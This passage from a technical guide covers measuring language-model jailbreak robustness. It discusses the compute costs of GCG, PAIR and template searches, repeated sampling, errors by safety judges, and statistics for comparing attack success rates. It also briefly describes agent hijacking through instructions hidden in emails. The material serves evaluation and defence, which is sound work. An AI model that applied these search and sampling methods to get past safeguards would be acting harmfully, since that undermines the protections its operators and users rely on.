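Suppose the phone company's router has 8 billion parameters and the tester runs GCG on ten messages of 100 tokens each. The judge only compares department names, so it adds no forward passes. Each step takes 132 forward passes (128 for the candidates, three for the gradient and one for the answer), or 211.2 TFLOPs. The search finds failures for six messages, at steps 1, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 7, and none for the other four.

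At a limit of four steps, the search has succeeded on five messages, so the risk is 50%. Those five took 13 steps in total. The other five messages took four steps each, which adds 20. The average is 3.3 steps per message, and 3.3 × 211.2 = 697 TFLOPs. The other points come from the same calculation:

| Step limit | Risk | Average steps | Average TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 211 |
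| 2 | 30% | 1.9 | 401 |
| 4 | 50% | 3.3 | 697 |
| 10 | 60% | 6.0 | 1,267 |

Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise each curve with its compute to 50% risk, the average compute at the lowest step limit where the search succeeds on half of the items. For GCG, it is 697 TFLOPs here. If a rewriting search uses 7.2 TFLOPs per step, needs a limit of eight steps to reach 50%, and takes 6.4 steps per message on average, its compute to 50% risk is 46 TFLOPs. GCG therefore uses about 15 times as much compute, although it looks twice as effective by step count.

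Their other summary, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute. For the GCG curve above, this is 470 / 1,267 = 0.37. This is the curve's average height, which doesn't measure efficiency, because if every step took ten times as much compute, the area and the largest average compute would both grow tenfold and the result would still be 0.37. Ehghaghi and colleagues report their values in risk per TFLOP, a unit this formula can't produce, so they must have calculated them some other way. Compute to 50% risk is easier to interpret.

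### What the comparison of ten models found

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. They allowed at most ten steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds. They ran all three searches on nine of the models and tested the tenth only with strings that GCG had found on another model.

Four of the models are successive versions of Tulu 3. The first, the base model, was trained only to predict text. The second adds training on example answers (SFT), the third adds training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and the fourth adds reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR). SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

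Each cell gives the success rate on HarmBench after ten steps, followed by the compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 100% (59.3) | 100% (11.2) | 100% (9.2) |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | 31% (not reached) | 42% (not reached) | 50% (52.4) |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 52% (521.2) | 75% (79.9) | 67% (40.9) |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 54% (503.6) | 79% (72.4) | 90% (25.7) |
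| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% (20.0) | 99% (15.5) | 99% (8.2) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% (173.7) | 97% (33.9) | 98% (13.4) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% (399.7) | 97% (38.9) | 94% (22.8) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% (not reached) | 98% (31.3) | 86% (21.2) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% (189.0) | 75% (44.8) | 83% (24.5) |

The TFLOP figures are lower than the minimum given by the compute formulas. A search needs at least one step to reach 50% risk. One step of GCG on the base Tulu 3 model should take about 246 TFLOPs, but the reported figure is 59.3. The template figure is 9.2, though one step should take about 36. Both figures are about a quarter of the expected one-step value. If every figure is too low by the same factor, comparisons within the table still hold, but a tester shouldn't compare these numbers with TFLOP counts from another study.

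Training after SFT made Tulu 3 easier for every search to break. The template search's success rate rose from 50% on the SFT version to 90% on the final version. Testing only the SFT version would therefore overstate the robustness of the model that users receive.

The results for model size are harder to interpret, because a larger model takes more compute to run even if it fails just as easily. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, compute to 50% risk rises 20-fold under GCG but only 2.8-fold under the template search. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model much better against gradient searches. By the formulas above, however, a GCG step takes about 4.8 times as much compute on the 7B model as on the 0.5B one. A template step takes only 1.1 times as much, because most of its compute goes to the judge, which stays the same. Measured in steps, the increase is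 roughly fourfold for GCG and 2.5-fold for the template search, a much smaller difference.

Which version of Qwen3-4B looks safer depends on the search. The attack success rate is 36% for the original model and 67% for its safety-trained version under GCG, but 98% and 75% under PAIR. The same reversal appears on JailbreakBench, although that set shares some requests with the first. A tester who ran only one search would have reached a confident conclusion about the safety training, and the other search would have contradicted it.

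Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL learned to refuse requests written in natural language and that GCG's odd strings fall outside that training. Their experiments don't test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that GCG targeted the same opening phrase on every model, and the original Qwen3-4B is less likely to begin its answers that way.

The reversal is visible in the success rates without any measure of compute. The curves also show that, under PAIR, the original model has the lower risk at small budgets and SafeRL does at larger ones. Under the template search, the final rates differ by only three points, but SafeRL's curve stays below the original's throughout.

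### What ten gradient steps leave out

A ten-step limit restricts GCG far more than the other two searches. GCG starts from a string of 20 identical tokens and changes at most one per step. Since the first test uses the starting string, the search can make only nine swaps before the tenth test, so at least 11 of the 20 tokens are unchanged. GCG usually runs for 250 or 500 steps, with 512 candidates per step.

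In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) give evidence of how much a short run can miss. They ran GCG for 250 steps and compared the strings from different stages, drawing 50 responses for each request. For a version of Llama 2 7B with extra safety training, the success rate rose from 4% after five steps to 52% after 250. For a version of Llama 3 8B with a different defence, it rose only from 7% to 11% over the same steps.

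"Not reached" in the table above therefore means only that GCG didn't reach 50% within ten steps. A longer run could raise its 36% success rate on Qwen3-4B a lot or hardly at all. Since longer runs help much more on some models than on others, they could also change which of the two Qwen3-4B versions looks safer under GCG. The 98% under PAIR is more informative because a longer search can't remove failures that have already occurred.

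### Discounting late successes

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose combining success and effort in a single score. Their reasoning is that every extra prompt gives the operator of a live system another chance to notice a search and stop it. Let S be 1 if the search succeeds on an item and 0 if it fails, K the number of steps after the first, and N the largest number of extra steps allowed. The item's score is

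$$Z = \max\left\{0,\; S - c\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

with c = 0.2, and the step-discounted success rate is the average of Z over all items. A success on the first step counts as 1, a success halfway through counts as 0.95, and one at the limit counts as 0.8. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the score alongside the ordinary success rate.

They tested three older open models on JailbreakBench with GCG (250 steps), PAIR (20 steps) and PAP. PAP rewrites the prompt only once, so no discount applies to it.

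| Model | GCG | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54% → 45.3% | 17% → 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% → 39.0% | 31% → 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53% → 45.1% | 60% → 48.0% | 60.8% |

All three PAIR scores are exactly 0.8 times the ordinary rate, the largest discount the formula allows. This means that Menon and Cheng counted all 20 steps for every PAIR success, whether the failure appeared early or late. GCG's discounts correspond to successes at around step 220 of 250. Menon and Cheng suggest that PAIR's scores fall more because each of its steps uses more resources, but the formula does not include resources per step.

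The score also depends heavily on N, which differs between searches. A PAIR success after 20 steps loses 0.2, but a GCG success after 20 steps loses only about 0.001. If both searches had used a limit of 250, PAIR's score on Zephyr would have been 59.9% instead of 48.0%. The quadratic form and the value of c are also choices, and neither is supported by data on how often operators detect a search.

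Counting GCG's steps as visible prompts is also doubtful. GCG needs the model's weights, so someone can run all 250 steps on a private copy and send only the final prompt to the live system. The score also leaves out the hundreds of candidates in each step. Reporting the success rate and the median number of prompts per success would give readers more information with fewer assumptions.

### Sampling the same prompt again

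Many systems choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get different responses. If each independent response has a probability p of being a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n responses is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each response fails with probability p = 0.01, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n = 100 independent responses is 63%. A test that draws a single response would miss the failure 99 times out of 100.

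Whether the 63% matters depends on how people use the system. If the router misroutes a certain message 1% of the time, a customer who sends it once faces a 1% risk, while the 63% applies to someone who can resend it until the router gets it wrong. If the router answers with one token, the tester can read p from the model's output probabilities instead of sampling. If the router always picks the most probable token, resending the message will normally give the same result.

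As with restarts, the formula gives the wrong answer when p is an average over many items. Beyer and colleagues sent Llama 3.1 8B a set of harmful requests up to 1,000 times each, with no edits. On average, 12% of single responses were failures.

| Responses per request | Measured success rate | Formula with p = 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 31% | 72% |
| 100 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 71% | over 99.9% |

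The formula overestimates the gain because the model fails often on some requests and very rarely on others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the same effect. It tested whether instructions hidden in emails and files could divert an AI agent from its user's task. Trying each of five hijacking tasks 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, while the formula would have predicted almost 100%.

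A tester can instead estimate p for each item and average the results, but this tends to give figures that are too low. Suppose a message has a 0.5% chance of failing on each response. A sample of 100 responses has a 61% chance of including no failures, in which case the tester would estimate p as zero. Yet the message has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 responses.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, reduce this error by modelling how p varies between items. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the number of failures on each item and extend the measured rate from n attempts to a larger number N:

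$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here α comes from the fitted curve, and a larger α means the success rate rises faster. If the rate is 60% after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the estimated rate after 1,000 attempts is 80%.

Feng and colleagues checked the method on 12 combinations of search, model and judge, using 100 attempts to predict the rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points and the largest was about six. Estimating p separately for each item gave an average error of 12.04 points. The beta distribution has no items with p exactly zero, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Some of the router's messages may never go to the wrong department, so a prediction far beyond the measured range could be badly wrong.

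No model is necessary when the tester has drawn at least as many responses as the target number. If c of n responses are failures, the chance that a random N of them include at least one is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{N} \Big/ \binom{n}{N}$$

If two of ten responses fail, the estimated chance of at least one failure in three responses is 53%. The estimate uses all ten responses, so it varies less than one based on only three.

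### Dividing compute between search and sampling

Sampling matters for comparisons because it takes so little compute. Beyer and colleagues ran five searches, including GCG and PAIR, on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompt from every step and drew many responses to each one, so they could calculate what each search would have achieved with fewer steps and more responses at the same total compute.

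On Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step took about as much compute as generating 90 responses of 256 tokens, and a step of one other search was equivalent to nearly 400. The usual GCG test generates a single response at the end, using less than 0.01% of the compute. Shifting some compute from search steps to generating responses raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points at equal total compute. To match the original searches' success rates, the best allocation often used 100 to 200 responses and up to 100 times less total compute.

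The number of responses can also change which model looks more robust. These are the success rates for two of the models:

| Search | Gemma 3 1B, 1 response | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 response | Gemma 3 1B, 50 responses | Llama 3.1 8B, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 25% | 32% | 73% | 65% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% | 37% | 84% | 68% |
| PAIR | 18% | 12% | 44% | 36% |

Under GCG, Gemma looks more robust than the other model with one response and less robust with 50. With only 100 requests, gaps of seven or eight points could easily come from the choice of requests, so the GCG figures alone are weak evidence of a real reversal. REINFORCE-GCG, a variant that uses a judge's scores to guide the search, gives clearer evidence that extra responses affect the two models differently, because the models are level with one response and 16 points apart with 50.

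More responses also give the judge more chances to wrongly mark one as a failure. Human labellers checked 400 responses that the judge had marked as failures and confirmed only slightly more than half. After Beyer and colleagues corrected for these errors, GCG's rates with 50 responses fell by only three percentage points on these two models, because most of the successful runs contained several failures.

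The study also suggests that only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, found consistently better prompts as the search went on. PAIR draws a new response at every step, so some of its apparent progress may come from the extra responses instead of better prompts. A tester can check for this by sending the original prompt as many times as the search sends edited ones. If the two success rates are similar, the failures come from the model's randomness rather than the edits.

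### How much a high cost proves

Ehghaghi and colleagues compare their approach to the work factor in computer security, the effort it takes to break a system. They argue that a developer only needs a model whose failures take more effort to find than they are worth, not one that never fails. Measuring effort distinguishes a model that fails on the first attempt from one that fails on the tenth, while both count as failures in a ten-step test's success rate.

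The measured compute covers only the searches that someone has tried, so it is an upper bound on what the most efficient search would need, just as a search gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Beyer and colleagues lowered the compute bound by a factor of up to 100 by drawing more responses, without improving the searches themselves. A developer who had relied on the earlier figure would have overestimated the compute needed to break the model by the same factor.

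People can also reuse a prompt once they have found it. If a string that took 697 TFLOPs to find misroutes 1,000 messages, the search took 0.7 TFLOPs per failure, less than running the router once. Reuse can also reduce the compute a search needs. Chen, Wei and colleagues had a much higher success rate when they started each search from the string found for the previous request. Strings found on a small model sometimes work on a larger one, which reduces the compute further.

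The absolute costs in these studies are also small. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, Ehghaghi and colleagues' GCG runs would cost 3 to 10 cents per request, and the cheaper searches would cost a cent or less. If a search costs a fraction of a cent, a 20-fold increase won't deter anyone who has a reason to continue.

Measures of search effort, such as query counts and compute, are useful for comparing searches on the same model and for deciding how to allocate a testing budget. They are much weaker evidence that a model is safe from someone who wants it to fail. They hardly matter for ordinary typos and rewordings, because customers make those changes without searching for them.

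### Choosing and stating a budget

The right budget depends on the claim. To get the lowest upper bound on robust accuracy, the tester should use as large a budget as possible, run several kinds of search, and continue until extra compute and restarts stop producing new failures. To estimate what an outside user could do, the tester should count the prompts sent to the live system, base the limit on that system's actual restrictions, and set a separate limit for work on private copies.

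Equal FLOPs are fairer than equal steps for comparing searches on one model. But they would allow a longer search on the smaller model when comparing models of different sizes. Beyer and colleagues avoid this by dividing FLOPs by the number of parameters, so each model gets roughly the same number of steps and responses.

Whatever the unit, the tester should state these details along with the search settings:

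- The limit per item and the average amount used, including items for which the search found no failure.
- Whether the total includes gradients, rewriting models and the judge.
- The number of responses per prompt, the sampling settings, and whether a single failure is enough to count.
- Any earlier work that the search relies on, such as strings from other items or a specially trained rewriting model.

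For the router, the statement could be: "The search runs up to 250 GCG steps of 512 candidates per message and stops when the router first picks a wrong department. If no step causes a failure, the router answers the lowest-loss prompt 50 more times at its normal sampling settings." With the 8-billion-parameter model and messages of 100 tokens, the steps take at most about 206,000 TFLOPs per message and the 50 extra answers take about 80, which adds less than 0.05% to the compute.

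## Judging success and comparing rates

Free text is harder to judge than the router's one-word answers. Suppose the phone company also has an assistant that answers customers' questions and should decline requests unrelated to phones, such as one for a pancake recipe. A search looks for edits that make the assistant give the recipe anyway. Safety tests work the same way, with harmful requests in place of the recipe request.

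### How a reply becomes a counted failure

Testers use five main kinds of judge, and all of them can miscount:

| Judge | How it decides | Example of a miscount |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer check | Compares the reply with a stored answer | Marks "fourteen pounds fifty" wrong because the stored answer is "£14.50" |
| Refusal-phrase matching | Counts a failure unless the reply contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" | Counts "That isn't something I cover" as a recipe |
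| Classifier | A model trained on labelled replies assigns a label | Flags "I can't help with flour, eggs or frying pans" because of its vocabulary |
| Language-model judge | A general-purpose model follows written instructions for judging | Flags "Sure, here's a great recipe!" although no recipe follows |
| Human review | A person reads the reply | Rejects a recipe with no quantities that another reviewer would count |

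The result of phrase matching also depends on the length of the reply. Suppose the assistant replies, "Mix flour, eggs and milk, then fry. I'm sorry, I should only discuss phones." The program finds "I'm sorry" and counts a refusal, even though the customer has the recipe. If the test cut the reply off after the first sentence, the program would find no refusal phrase and count a failure.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which supplied the requests for several of the safety tests above, found that reply length could change a phrase-matching success rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers had used different lengths, so readers couldn't compare their rates. *HarmBench* fixed the length at 512 tokens and introduced a measure that depends less on it.

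The judge can still make errors when all replies have a standard length. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that extra text at the end of a harmful reply rarely makes it harmless. If the success rate falls as replies get longer, it is probably because the judge's error rate varies with length. A very short limit can also hide real failures by cutting the assistant off before it reaches the recipe, so the test should allow replies as long as the ones customers receive.

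Language-model judges can accept replies with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o marked punctuation, such as a single colon, as a correct answer up to 35% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a milder form of the same problem in small models that grade maths and reasoning. For the three best judges, roughly 60–65% of errors came from accepting wrong answers. The judges also rejected some correct solutions to competition problems because of unusual notation.

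A lenient judge can make the attack success rate (ASR) too low or too high. In a search for wrong answers, accepting a wrong answer as correct lowers the ASR because a model failure goes uncounted. In a search for recipes, accepting an empty reply as a recipe raises it by counting a failure that didn't occur.

The style of a reply can also affect a judge's verdict. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 model outputs, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. Human labels for the rewritten outputs agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The table shows the share of harmful outputs that each of four safety judges missed.

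| Judge | Original wording | Rewritten as a story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% | 2% |

With only 50 harmful outputs, each one accounts for two percentage points. Even so, the HarmBench classifier went from missing six outputs to missing 18, a rise of 24 points that is too large to attribute to chance. Rewriting the outputs as bullet points changed no judge's rate by more than two points. A model that tends to answer in stories could therefore look safer than one that answers in lists, even if both comply equally often.

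A tester can check a judge for such weaknesses before the search begins. Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on three kinds of awkward reply. For the assistant, these would be a refusal followed by the recipe, a paragraph about the weather, and a recipe for soup. Only the first should count as a failure. Many classifiers from earlier studies did badly on tests like these.

### Searches also find the judge's mistakes

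A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies seems accurate when it reads one reply per item. If a search tries 50 prompts and stops at the first flagged reply, the judge has 50 chances to make that mistake. When the errors are independent, the share of harmless items with at least one false failure is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

| False positives per reply | 1 try | 50 tries | 500 tries |
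|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 2% | 2% | 64% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the search can make the assistant give a recipe for ten of 100 requests. With a 2% false-positive rate and 50 tries per request, the tester would report about 67 failures, of which ten would be real and 57 would be false positives from the other 90 requests. More tries would raise the total further, but all the added failures would be false positives.

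The judge's errors often won't be independent. If it wrongly flags 20% of the replies to 10% of requests and none of the replies to the others, its overall false-positive rate is still 2%. But 50 tries per request would produce false failures for only about 10% of requests. The tester has to measure the false-positive rate per request, because the rate per reply doesn't determine it.

Judge errors inflate the measured success rate more when the judge's score also guides the search, because the search then keeps edits whose replies the judge overrates, along with edits that work. Mazeika and colleagues recommend a held-out judge, one that the search has not used. They found that several earlier studies had reported success on the same measure that those studies' own methods optimised.

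A held-out judge helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first judge's. If a single judge wrongly flags 2% of replies, the chance of at least one false failure in 50 tries is 64%. Requiring a second judge with the same error rate to agree lowers that chance to 2% if the two judges' mistakes are independent, but only to 55% if the second judge repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes.

### An audit of safety judges

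*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often this happens. The researchers ran five kinds of search or sampling on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and collected 6,642 human labels. Labellers rated how far each reply complied with the request on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the reply wouldn't work.

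For each combination of model and search, the researchers then compared four judges with the human labels on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The HarmBench classifier scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unedited requests and 58% on the larger Gemma model's. Accuracy also varied with the search and the subject of the request. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't fix this, because on some sets the judges' scores barely separated harmful replies from harmless ones.

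These figures cover only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled only those. This excluded most of the obvious refusals, so the judges may be wrong about far fewer than half of all replies. For example, a judge that is right about 900 plain refusals and half of 100 flagged replies has an overall accuracy of 95%. But the ASR depends heavily on the flagged replies, so a judge with high overall accuracy can still produce a misleading ASR.

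It is also hard to tell how many of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong, because the paper's percentages don't match its counts. The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% and 5,205 harmless replies as 22%, but the counts give roughly the reverse.

Agreement between judges did not reliably show that they were right. On some requests, they agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. When the other three judges were all wrong about a reply, one judge was right only 17% of the time and another 30%. A majority vote would preserve many of these errors.

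The researchers also offer a set of 41 requests on which judges do better, averaging 70% accuracy. They chose those requests by the judges' accuracy on them, so some of the improvement comes from the selection. A test that uses only these requests also leaves out the kinds of harm that are hardest to judge.

Best-of-N makes random character changes to a prompt, up to 10,000 times in this study, and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of all the methods before correction and the lowest after it. The researchers conclude that some of its reported success comes from the judge's mistakes.

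One correction multiplies the attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real failures. This is right when each flagged item has one flagged reply, but it can underestimate the ASR when items have several. Suppose a search finds flagged replies for 90% of items and the precision is 30%, so the corrected ASR is 27%. If each of those items has five flagged replies, and each reply has an independent 30% chance of being a real failure, then 83% of those items contain at least one real failure and the true ASR is 75%. But if each item's flagged replies are either all real or all false, the true ASR is 27%.

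In their study of repeated sampling, Beyer and colleagues accounted for runs with several flagged replies by estimating the chance that at least one was correctly flagged. This correction barely changed GCG's success rates on two of the models. They regard the corrected rates as conservative for two reasons. They measured the judge's precision on runs with only one flagged reply, where a mistake was most likely, and they did not correct for replies the judge should have flagged but missed.

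The two papers are compatible because extra attempts can find both more real failures and more false ones. The balance depends on the method and the number of attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per item instead of stopping at the first. To find out how many items really fail, a person should read each item's flagged replies until they find a real failure or have read them all.

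### What the success rate estimates

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates can measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a quantity that the tester should define beforehand. This definition, called a probabilistic threat model, specifies what counts as a failure, the population of requests the claim covers, and the conditions, such as access to the model. The judge may poorly match the definition of failure, and the test items may poorly represent the population of requests. The tester must also specify how many attempts each item gets and how to combine their results.

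They argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the quantities are worth comparing and each attack success rate (ASR) is a valid measurement of its quantity. A narrow confidence interval can't make up for failing either requirement.

Let s(r) be 1 if reply r is a real failure and 0 if it isn't. For a request x drawn from the population D, with replies r₁ to r_K, a single attempt and K attempts estimate different probabilities:

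$$\alpha_{1} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[s(r_1) = 1\big], \qquad \alpha_{K} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{k \le K} s(r_k) = 1\Big]$$

Chouldechova and colleagues found these two mixed up in a published comparison. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) reported success rates of 89% for a method that varies the model's sampling settings and 31% for GCG, both on Llama 2 13B-chat. The sampling method generated 392 responses per request, and a scoring model picked the best one. GCG generated only one response, using its final prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. A fairer test would also have allowed GCG 392 attempts, one with each of 392 strings from its run.

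They then tested how much the sampling settings mattered. For 100 requests, they drew 49 responses at each of 49 settings, and added two higher temperatures. Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

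An unchanged average can hide such a large effect. Suppose the assistant always gives the recipe for two of ten requests at a low temperature and never for the other eight. At a higher temperature, it gives the recipe 60% of the time for those two and 10% for the rest. Averaged over the ten requests, the failure rate for a single response is 20% at both temperatures, but the chance of at least one failure in 49 responses rises from 20% to over 99%.

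Repeated sampling can also rival elaborate searches. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unedited requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods in the original study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, and few deployed systems run at such a high temperature. Still, a search that gets 50 attempts should have to outperform 50 attempts with the original prompt.

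"Top-1" success rate, a common term in safety papers, can mean either the success rate of the best single edit or the share of items that fail under at least one edit, which can be much higher. The rate also depends on whether the tester chose the edit on the same 100 messages used to measure it or on separate ones, because an edit usually does best on the messages that helped to select it.

### When the judge treats two models differently

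Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the true failure rate is α, the judge flags a share TPR of real failures and a share FPR of harmless replies, and each item gets one reply, the expected success rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both fail 50% of the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The expected success rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's errors on the two models would have to look like this:

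| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless replies flagged (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

If people label enough replies from each model to estimate these rates, the tester can reverse the calculation:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives 50% for both models. When a search makes many attempts per item, TPR and FPR must be measured per item rather than per reply, because a 2% error rate per reply may become a 64% error rate per item. The correction is also very unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because the judge then barely distinguishes successes from failures.

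Judges can disagree enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) for one search on two Claude models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%. At least one ranking must be wrong, but you can't tell which from the success rates alone.

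### Problems with the test items

The items can also make a test invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Complying with one would clearly have broken the rules, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model *could* do something instead of asking it to. A success rate above 80% on such items is weak evidence that the model breaks the rules.

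Error rates are also hard to compare across categories. If the router misroutes 30% of billing messages and 10% of technical ones, it may be worse at handling billing, or the tester may have written harder billing messages. The comparison makes sense if both sets are random samples of real customer messages, because the rates then estimate how often the router misroutes each category in use.

The critique that measured how chat templates change GCG's results also lists general faults in safety datasets. They are small and fragmented, with repetitive items and ambiguous definitions of harm. Most cover only English and a single message, and researchers test on different subsets. The critique also finds that researchers use many different judges and rarely check the verdicts by hand, and it warns that judges' errors vary with the model and the search.

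These faults affect the phone company's test too. Twenty versions of "my bill is too high" give less information than twenty different complaints. If two suppliers each choose their own 50 messages from a set of 500, the choice of messages may explain the difference in their results.

### Intervals for items and runs

For n independent items and a measured success rate p, the standard error and an approximate 95% interval are

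$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$$

With 40 failures in 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 30% to 50%. Halving its width takes four times as many items. The normal approximation used here fails when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, where an exact binomial interval is safer.

Repeated runs on the same message are not independent, and treating them as if they were can make the standard error too small. Suppose a tester runs a search five times on each of 100 messages and succeeds in 200 of the 500 runs. Treating these as 500 independent results gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. But if the search succeeds every time on 40 messages and never on the other 60, the extra runs add no information about other messages, and the standard error is 4.9 points, the same as with one run per message. The tester should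 calculate the share of successful runs for each message, then divide the standard deviation of those shares by the square root of the number of messages.

That method assumes each message has its own independent random draws. If the search reuses strings from one message to the next, the interval has to be calculated from the differences between whole runs, and three runs are too few to give a useful interval. In that case, reporting each seed's result is better than reporting a narrow interval that reflects only the variation between messages.

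A search that finds no failures on 100 independent items may still have a nonzero success rate. If its true success rate is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)^100, which equals 5% when p = 2.95%. The upper 95% bound on the success rate is therefore about 3%. For n items, the bound is roughly 3/n.

The 3% bound applies only to that search, with that budget, on items from the same population. If the judge misses 20% of real failures, the bound rises to about 3.7%. If the 100 items are ten messages, each in ten near-identical wordings, the tester has closer to ten independent items, and the bound rises to about 26%.

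When two models face the same items, the tester should compare them item by item. Let b be the number of items on which only model A fails and c the number on which only model B fails. The difference in success rates and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, out of 100 messages, both models fail on 30, only A fails on 14 and only B fails on 3. A then fails on 44% and B on 33%, and the paired 95% interval for the 11-point difference runs from about 3 to 19 points. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would give an interval from −2 to 24 points, which includes zero. The paired interval is narrower because messages that are easy or hard for both models don't add to the uncertainty.

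### Repairing a comparison of two assistants

A supplier offers the phone company two assistants and claims that B is twice as good as A at keeping to the subject of phones. The claim rests on these invented results:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 written by staff | 80 taken from customer messages |
| Attempts per request | 50 edited prompts | 1 edited prompt |
| Reply limit | 60 tokens | 512 tokens |
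| Judge | Refusal phrases | Language model |
| Success rate | 62% | 31% |

The rates measure different things, so no statistical test can make them comparable. A had 50 times as many chances to fail and was tested on different requests, and its judge may have counted every unusual refusal as a failure.

To repair it, the company first defines its measure as the share of customers' off-topic requests for which a specified search, limited to ten edited prompts, gets the assistant to give what the customer asked for. It draws 200 such requests at random from its records and removes duplicates. It runs the search separately on each assistant with the same allowed edits, the normal sampling settings and a limit of 512 tokens. A language-model judge flags possible failures, and people then check the flagged replies without knowing which assistant wrote them.

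The judge flags at least one reply for 90 of A's requests and 84 of B's, so A looks slightly worse. But the reviewers confirm a failure for only 52 of A's requests, compared with 76 of B's. Many of A's flagged replies are friendly refusals that mention the food by name.

| | B fails | B does not fail |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 40 | 12 |
| A does not fail | 36 | 112 |

The confirmed rates are 26% for A and 38% for B. The difference is 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 19 points by the paired formula.

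The reviewers also check whether the judge missed any failures. They read all ten replies for 50 of each assistant's unflagged requests and find no missed failures. For A, this puts an upper bound of about 6% on the share of its 110 unflagged requests that were missed failures, or six or seven requests. Even if A had that many and B had none, B's failure rate would still be about nine points higher. The company can conclude that B answers off-topic requests more often than A under this search with ten edited prompts, which is the opposite of the supplier's claim.

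## Testing a deployed system

The phone company may not have a copy of the router's weights. If a supplier runs the router on its own servers, the company can only send it messages and read the answers. It can't see what happens to a message on the way to the model, and the supplier can change the product at any time.

### What the tester loses

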